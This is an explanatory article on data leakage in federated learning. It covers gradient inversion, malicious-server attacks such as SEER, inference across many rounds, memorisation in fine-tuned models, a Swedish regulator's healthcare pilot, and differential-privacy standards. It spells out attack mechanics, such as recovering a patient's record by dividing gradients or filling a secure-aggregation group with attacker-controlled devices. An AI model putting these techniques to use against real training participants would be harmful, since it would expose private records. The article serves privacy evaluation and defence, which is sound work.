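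The quality of the recovered texts depends on the optimiser. Shi and colleagues measure similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Average scores were 0.95 or higher with plain SGD but ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose first step preserves little more than the gradient's signs. Even with AdamW, the content can still be clear when the wording is damaged. In one example, "Beyoncé announced a hiatus from her music career" became "Beyoncy announced several hiatus beside hers music career".

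This system meets only two of the six conditions of a worst-case test: the update has no noise, and the server knows the weights. An upper limit proved for ordinary weights does not cover this system, because an attacker cannot generally work out the gradient at altered weights from the gradient at ordinary ones. Differential privacy covers this case if each client clips its update and adds enough noise before sending it, because the guarantee then holds for any weights the server sends.

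### Can clients notice?

Garov and colleagues found that clients could detect all the earlier malicious-server attacks. Some attacks leave obvious patterns in the weights, such as image filters with a single non-zero entry. Attacks that magnify one example show up in the gradients, which the client can check before sending anything. For each layer it computes

largest ‖gᵢ‖ / (sum of all ‖gᵢ‖ − largest ‖gᵢ‖)

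where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of example i's gradient, and takes the highest value over the layers. Four gradients of length 1 give 0.33, but if one has length 100, the ratio is 33. Honest models occasionally produce high values too, for instance after overfitting. Garov and colleagues consider those warnings correct, because such a gradient really does expose an example.

The table shows their results on 100 batches of 128 photographs. LOKI is an attack that adds layers to the network.

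| Attack | Recovered an image | Recovered an image undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, strongest setting | 77% | 4% |
| The same, weaker setting | 63% | 8% |
| The same, weakest setting | 8% | 1% |
| LOKI | 100% | 0% |
| SEER | 90% | 90% |

In SEER, Garov and colleagues' own attack, the server trains the shared weights together with a secret decoder that cancels the gradients of every image except one, such as the brightest. The client does not have the decoder, so it sees no example that stands out. SEER also recovered an image 41% to 53% of the time when the updates of four or eight clients were summed. But it was "undetected" only in the sense that it passed the checks in the same paper, which its designers had built it to pass.

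*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that an attack cannot be both highly effective and stealthy in a realistic system. Clients' software normally loads weights into an architecture it already has, so it rejects or ignores any layer the server adds. The SEER attack depends on BatchNorm, which ties the images in a batch together and so lets the server choose weights that isolate the brightest one. Modern networks often use other kinds of normalisation, and several local steps would overwrite the weights the server chose.

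These are good reasons to doubt the 90% figure, but they do not make the attack harmless. By Wang and Li's own calculation, an attacker without BatchNorm can still hope to isolate an image in about 37% of batches. Their argument about local steps is plausible, but they support it only with reasoning and an earlier finding that SEER weakens after a few rounds, and offer no new experiment.

Wang and Li also propose a detector. The client trains briefly on 128 examples and checks whether statistics of the most vulnerable layers change abnormally, which takes less than a second. An honest model's readings stayed below 4,000. Under the attack by Wen and colleagues, some readings reached nearly 100 billion, but others were only about 2,160, which is within the honest range. Wang and Li report detection figures only for this attack, which the gradient ratio already detects, and they don't report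 a false alarm rate.

Rejecting unfamiliar layers does not help when the server is supposed to supply the adapter. Clients would not notice the small drop in performance either. In one comparison by Shi and colleagues, accuracy was 84.2% with the altered adapter and 85.3% without it. But the altered adapter has identical rows of weights and unusual biases, and Shi and colleagues suggest that clients look for these. They expect that disguising these traces would make the attack less effective.

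A server can also attack only a few users in a few rounds. Boenisch and colleagues point out that those users cannot tell whether their weights came from normal training. They suggest publishing the weights so that users can check that they all received the same ones. This would expose the trick that isolates one client in Shi and colleagues' attack, but the server could still recover texts from the whole group without knowing who wrote them. It could also fill the rest of the group with devices it controls that contribute only zeros, so that the sum equals the victim's update.

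### What accumulates over many rounds

A client may take part in dozens of rounds, and weak evidence from each can add up. Li and colleagues study an attacker who wants to know a trait a that all the records in a client's batch share. After R rounds, the attacker combines the estimates with

log P(a | all rounds) = Σ log P(a | round i) − (R − 1)·log P(a) + constant

The second term prevents the attacker from counting the initial belief R times. Suppose the trait is initially as likely to be present as absent, and each round alone would put the probability that it is present at 60%. The odds that it is present are then 1.5 to 1 after one round and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, after ten, which is a probability of 98%.

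On census records, this attacker inferred gender with an AUROC of 0.999 and found 98% of positive cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. On hospital records, the AUROC was 0.81 and the attacker found only 16%, perhaps because the gender of nearly a fifth of the patients was unknown.

The formula assumes that each round provides independent evidence, which favors the attacker. The clients in the study also use the same batch in every round. Errors in the attacker's estimates accumulate, and with only 100 sample records to learn from, an attacker who saw ten rounds did no better than one who saw five. Later rounds also reveal less because gradients shrink. The study covers shared traits and users' identities but not membership inference, although the calculation for noisy updates showed that repeated rounds help the attacker infer membership too.

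Many rounds can also undo secure aggregation. *Dealing Doubt* describes a 2021 attack by Lam and colleagues that treats the sums as a system of equations. Suppose clients A, B and C would send 2, 5 and 1 for one entry of the update. If A and B take part in the first round, A and C in the second, and B and C in the third, the server receives 7, 3 and 6. It can then calculate A's value as (7 + 3 − 6)/2 = 2. The server works out who took part in each round from records of how often each client participated. This simple form of the attack works only if each client's update stays much the same from round to round.

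The risk therefore depends on how often a client takes part in training. Wen and colleagues note that a phone may take part only once, whereas a hospital in a small network takes part in every round.

### What the attacker already knows

An attacker with a generative model of the client's kind of data can restrict the search to plausible images. In the *Learning to Invert* tests, this greatly reduced the error on exact gradients. *Dealing Doubt* notes that such attacks need a lot of computation and often assume the attacker knows the distribution of the victim's data.

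That knowledge does not always have to match the target data closely. Garov and colleagues trained SEER on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then used it on photographs of skin lesions. It recovered an image from 98% of batches, though skin may be easier to reproduce than a varied scene. On another collection of everyday photographs, the figure was 80%.

The results for text are less consistent. Shi and colleagues use sample texts to set the bands in their adapter, and samples on a related subject did not always work better than general ones. When they attacked GPT-2 clients that trained on clinical records with plain SGD, they recovered 69% of the texts using similar records as samples, 58% using general questions and answers, and 53% using health information for consumers. When the consumer health texts were the target, they recovered 42% using clinical records and 25% using general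 questions and answers.

Prior knowledge also makes a leak harder to measure, because the attacker might have guessed correctly without the gradient. Li and colleagues correct for this by measuring the advantage

(p − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

where p is the attacker's success rate and p₀ the rate from always guessing the most common answer. If 70% of clients have a trait and the attacker is right 85% of the time, the advantage is 0.5. An attacker who knows other facts about a record needs a stricter baseline, since those facts may already reveal the missing one. At the far end is the informed adversary, who knows every record but one.

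### The finished model

Even with secure aggregation, the finished model can leak training data. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), four clients fine-tuned Llama language models on Enron emails for 60 rounds. Each client took 200 local steps per round and used each email only once. The attacker is another client, but the basic attack only requires generating text with the model, which any user of the finished model can do.

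In one test, the attacker supplied the first 80% of an email and let the model write the rest. In the last ten rounds, the eight-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.5% of the endings almost perfectly. The researchers also searched the best 30% of the completions by hand for names, dates, phone numbers, email addresses and web links. After round 60, the model correctly supplied 44 of 118 such details, compared with 14 of 84 after round 3.

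The 44 details come from the most successful completions, so 37% is not the rate for emails in general. Some details, such as a name in a signature that appeared earlier in the email, may also have been easy to guess. The increase since round 3 is better evidence that training added to the leak.

A participating client can improve the attack by comparing two successive global models and favouring words whose probability has just risen. For the same model, Guo and colleagues report that this increased the leak, but they give the increase as 13.4% in their results section and 21.4% in their introduction. Someone who sees only the final model cannot make this comparison.

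An upper limit on what one update leaks does not cover what the final model leaks, although a limit for an attacker who held every update from every round would, because that attacker could compute the model. Leakage from an update can even fall as leakage from the model rises. Li and colleagues point out that a perfectly memorised record may produce no error and therefore no gradient, although the model could expose it.

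### One record or one person

A test on one example measures whether the attacker can recover that example, but a client may care more about what all their records reveal together. In Li and colleagues' test of user inference, the attacker has a gradient and sample records from five people, and must decide whose data produced the gradient. The attacker trains a network that places gradients from the same person close together, then picks the candidate whose sample gradient is nearest. With batches of eight and several rounds, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.89 on photographs of celebrities and 0.68 on speech recordings. The attacker recovers no photograph, so a reconstruction score would not measure this leak.

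The same distinction affects differential privacy. If a guarantee covers one record with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, changing that record alters the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.6. Changing all 20 records from one user can alter it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. The keyboard system's guarantee avoids this problem because it covers whole users.

Noise chosen to protect single records can also leave a trait that the records share exposed. Li and colleagues added noise with an ε of 97 per step and tried to infer gender from batches of 16 census records. Their usual attack had an advantage close to zero, but an attack that condensed the gradient differently reached 0.82. Reducing that to 0.06 took 15 times as much noise. An ε of 97 guarantees very little privacy even for one record, so the result shows more about the weakness of the first attack than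 about differential privacy.

The table assumes that someone has proved an upper limit on what any attack could learn about a single example from one noiseless update, computed at ordinary weights.

| What the test leaves out | What happens to the upper limit | What kind of limit would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious server | It can fail, because altered weights can make the update reveal more. | One that holds for any weights, such as differential privacy with noise added by each client |
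| Many rounds | It covers one round, and the total leak can grow with each round the client joins. | One for all rounds together |
| Prior knowledge | It holds if the proof allows for this knowledge. The score of a tested attack without it may be far too low. | One on how much the update improves the attacker's best guess |
| The finished model | It does not apply, because the model combines many updates. | Differential privacy for the released model |
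| Many records from one person | It covers one record but not what the records reveal together. | Differential privacy for everything a user contributes |

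## Should decisions about real systems rest on the worst case?

Most organisations have to decide whether to use federated learning before anyone proves limits like these. In autumn 2022 two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, joined a pilot in which the privacy authority IMY advised them on a model they wanted to train together. The model would predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Valadi and colleagues write that IMY raised the risk of gradient inversion and that the project therefore received no extension. IMY's own account differs, and shows that the decision depended less on a particular attack than on how much risk the authority would accept.

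### What the Swedish authority decided

The final report by the privacy authority IMY, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), describes a simple system with two healthcare providers. Each provider trains a model on its own patients' details, such as sex, age and length of stay, for an agreed number of passes. It then sends the model's weights to a central server, which combines the two sets and returns the result. The pilot used no real patient data.

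IMY thought each provider probably had a legal basis for training on its own patients' data. But it could not rule out that exchanging weights would disclose patients' data to the other provider. Such a disclosure needs its own legal basis, and Swedish law generally makes patient data secret. IMY did not ban the exchange, but it also did not assess whether an exception applied, so the providers still had an unresolved legal problem.

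The report names membership inference and model inversion, not gradient inversion. In both, the attacker is the other provider, which has the trained global model and its own patients' records. For membership inference, the attacker trains a second model to recognise from the global model's predictions whether a record was in the training data. Every patient in the data has heart failure, so correctly identifying a patient's record as part of it reveals their diagnosis.

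In model inversion, the attacker invents a patient and adjusts the details until the global model predicts almost certain readmission. IMY treats a prediction near 100% as a sign that the invented record matches a real one. This is weak evidence, because a good model should also predict a high risk for plausible patients who never existed. The method as described would also miss patients who were not readmitted.

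The report gives no success rate for either attack. The providers estimated that an attacker would need specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might then succeed. IMY called this "possible, albeit cumbersome" in its English summary.

So the decision rested on an attacker who was an ordinary participant with a fully trained model, not on a worst-case test of a single gradient. But the threshold was strict, since a disclosure that IMY could not rule out was enough to create the legal problem. IMY said its conclusion did not apply to all federated learning, and it listed possible remedies the pilot had not examined, including simpler models and differential privacy.

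IMY could have made a stronger case. With only two participants, each can work out exactly what the other sent. If the server takes a plain average of the weights,

w = (w_A + w_B)/2, so w_B = 2w − w_A

If provider A sent 0.4 for one weight and got back 0.7, provider B must have sent 1.0. Each provider therefore sees as much as an honest-but-curious server would. Secure aggregation would not help, because the sum contains only one other contribution. Valadi and colleagues' results do not show whether gradient inversion would then recover these patients' records. They tested only image models and say it remains open whether their conclusions hold for other kinds of data.

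### A change of tone

Valadi and colleagues also write that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning. They cite a government inquiry, *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), by Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, rather than IMY. The inquiry points out that the pilot did not combine federated learning with other privacy technology, and that doing so might have changed the outcome.

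IMY's later statements are also more encouraging. In *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2025), IMY recommends more funding for privacy technology and acknowledges complaints that uncertainty about the rules makes public bodies apply them very strictly, which holds back innovation. But it also says that no technique protects fully, and it mentions the pilot without revising the conclusion.

The pilot also led to more testing. According to AI Sweden's *Information-driven healthcare*, a project called LeakPro followed the pilot, and Valadi and colleagues published their attack code in that project. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the pilot, and one of the researchers works there, so the researchers were well placed to know how the pilot ended. Their explanation of why it ended is less certain, because patient secrecy was also an obstacle.

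### Three standards

The strictest standard is a guarantee against any attacker, as in differential privacy. The teams that build Google's keyboard models work to this standard. But someone has to choose ε, and the mathematics does not determine which value is acceptable for a hospital. The Swedish inquiry says wider use of differential privacy requires clear guidance on this choice, and proposes that the National Board of Health and Welfare explore the technique in healthcare.

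European data-protection law uses a more practical test. Under Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the inquiry explains it, whether data can identify someone depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include cost, time, the technology available and how it is developing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data and the likelihood of obtaining them through queries are both "insignificant". National regulators judge this case by case.

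The opinion concerns models, but the same question arises when a client sends its new weights, because it is then sending a model. "Insignificant" sounds more lenient than IMY's "cannot be ruled out". The Swedish pilot might still have failed, because a couple of weeks' work is a small obstacle for an organisation with specialists and a reason to attack.

Unlike differential privacy, the legal test can also take account of what the law forbids. The inquiry cites a 2016 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice under which data can be anonymous if the law prohibits identifying the person. The data in that case still counted as personal because the person could lawfully be identified through the authorities.

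One way to apply the legal test is the motivated-intruder test, in which a reasonably competent person without specialist knowledge tries to identify people using public sources. If the attempt fails, the protection counts as sufficient. Such a person is a poor model of the attacker in federated learning, who may run the server or employ the engineers who trained the model. According to the inquiry, there are no general guidelines for testing resistance to re-identification. As a result, organisations may add more protection than they need or decide not to share data at all.

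Regulators can also interpret similar uncertainty differently. The inquiry describes a 2022 project in which Norway's data-protection authority studied a plan for banks to take turns training a model to detect money laundering. The authority concluded that the risk of reconstructing personal data was low, but hard to judge because the technology was new. The Swedish pilot used different data and a different training procedure, so the two conclusions do not contradict each other. But an operator would probably go ahead after reading the Norwegian conclusion and stop after reading the Swedish one.

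The third standard weighs expected harm against lost benefit. If p is the probability of a leak, H the harm it would do and B the benefit of the project, the project should go ahead when

p·H < B

Valadi and colleagues lean towards this approach when they warn that both "over-fear" and "false reassurance" do real harm. It is the only one of the three standards that includes the benefit of a better model to patients. Its weakness is that nobody knows p. Suppose a project is worth 10 units and a leak would do 1,000 units of harm. The project is then worthwhile if p is below 1%. If honest estimates of p range from 0.1% to 5%, the expected harm is anywhere from 1 to 50 units, and the formula cannot show whether the project is worthwhile until someone narrows the range. The people harmed may also not be the ones who benefit.

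### The costs of the two errors

Too much caution can end a useful project or lead to so much added noise that the model predicts badly. The inquiry estimates that better data-sharing could be worth 30 to 80 billion kronor a year to Sweden, of which 10 to 40 billion depends directly on privacy technology. These figures cover the whole public sector and many techniques besides federated learning, so they are a poor guide to the value of any one hospital model, but they do show that refusing has an economic cost.

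False reassurance about privacy is harder to correct than a refusal to go ahead. A hospital can't change a leaked diagnosis the way it can change a leaked password, whereas providers who refuse a project can usually restart it when they have better evidence or protection. This is a good reason to test before launch, but a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because patients whom the model would have kept out of hospital can't get back the time they spend there during the delay.

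Operators can make a wrong decision less harmful as well as less likely. According to the inquiry, keeping protected data for only a short time leaves less opportunity to defeat the protection. A server that deletes each update as soon as it has averaged it leaves a future attacker much less data to exploit, though clients have to trust the server to delete the updates.

### What an evaluation should report

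Under any of these standards, a decision-maker needs to know how closely a test matched the system in question. The table lists what an evaluation should report, with example entries for two invented systems. In the first, a phone with one new message helps train a language model. In the second, a hospital with 200 patients trains a readmission model with one partner.

| What to report | Phone | Hospital |
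|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | The server sees this phone's update | The partner works out this hospital's weights by subtraction |
| Examples | One message | 200 patients, with 30 values each |
| Local steps | One | Ten, in batches of 20 |
| Noise | None | None |
| Aggregation | None | A plain average of two hospitals |
| State of the model | Already trained | Random starting weights |
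| Attacker's knowledge | The weights and the vocabulary | The weights, the training settings and its own patients |
| Effort behind the attack | One day with published code | Two weeks of a specialist's time |
| Most exposed record | The only message | The worst result among the 200, reported separately from the average |

The description of the model's state should include whether its normalisation layers were in training mode, which determined several of the image results. The effort spent on an attack matters most when the attack fails, because a failure after one day is much weaker evidence than a failure after two weeks.

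The tester should start from the worst case and relax one assumption at a time, to see what each change contributes.

### A phone with one new message

For this phone, the worst-case test is simply a description of the system. Published attacks recover single sentences almost completely under these conditions.

If the phone makes five passes over its message instead of one, it takes five steps, but the update still depends on a single message. Experiments in which clients repeated the same batch gave conflicting results, so the operator should not count on extra passes for protection.

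Next, the operator goes back to one step and adds secure aggregation over 1,000 phones. The server can no longer read the phone's individual update, but the sum may still reveal a name that no other phone has used. A malicious server can also isolate the phone's update by filling the rest of the group with its own devices.

Finally, each phone clips its update to a length of 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.13 to every entry. The noise in the sum of 1,000 updates then has a standard deviation of about 4, so the best attacker's advantage in detecting the phone's contribution is at most 0.10. This noise would be far too small without secure aggregation, so the operator has to test the two measures together as well as separately. The limit also rises with each round in which the phone uses the same message, so the operator should restrict how often it takes part.

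This noise is only 0.004 per entry in the average over 1,000 phones. The operator can probably accept that much noise in return for protection against any attacker, and so has little reason to argue about which attacks are likely.

### A hospital with 200 patients

The hospital's model has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 neurons and one output, for a total of 2,049 weights and biases. In the worst-case test, the update comes from one training step on one patient's data, and the partner recovers all 30 input values by dividing a hidden neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient. The test does not show what the partner could recover from an update computed on 200 patients.

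If the hospital instead puts all 200 patients into a single step, their records contain 6,000 values in total, about three times as many as the gradient has entries. But sex has only a few possible values and age is a whole number, so the true records are much easier to narrow down than one would expect from this count. A very unusual patient may also be the only one whose record activates some neuron, and the partner can then recover that patient's values by the same division.

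With ten steps in batches of 20, the partner has to simulate the hospital's training to attack most of the records. The extra steps don't protect the unusual patient if no one else activates that neuron at any step and the hospital uses plain SGD, because the division still recovers the patient's record. Extra steps can therefore lower the average leak without protecting the most exposed patient.

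Adding hospitals helps more. With ten hospitals of the same size and secure aggregation, a partner that subtracts its own update is left with the sum of the other nine, which covers 1,800 patients. A neuron then exposes a patient in this way only if it responds to that patient and to none of the other 1,799. The partner can still query the finished model, as in the attacks IMY described, so the evaluation also needs a membership test.

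Noise does more harm to the hospitals' training than to the phones'. Suppose each of the ten hospitals sends an update after every step, computed from 20 patients, and clips each patient's gradient to a length of at most 1. They want noise of 4 in the sum, as the phones did. The table shows how this affects the average gradient over all 200 patients in the step, which has a length of at most 1 without noise.

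| | Noise each hospital adds | Noise per entry in the average | Total length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without secure aggregation | 4 | 0.063 | 2.9 |
| With secure aggregation | 1.26 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

Without secure aggregation, the noise vector is about three times as long as the longest possible gradient. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments on four open datasets, where combining differential privacy with secure aggregation significantly improved the balance between privacy and usefulness.

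Even with secure aggregation, the noise is nearly as large as the largest possible gradient, so the hospitals have to measure how much accuracy they lose. The protection also weakens as training continues. An attacker's advantage against one patient is at most 0.10 after one pass over the data and at most 0.42 after 20 passes.

The hospitals should use the noisy model if it predicts readmissions nearly as well as the noiseless one. If it does not, they can still make a case under the legal standard, but they need evidence from attacks run with a partner's access, skills and time, and they should judge that evidence by the result for the most exposed patient.
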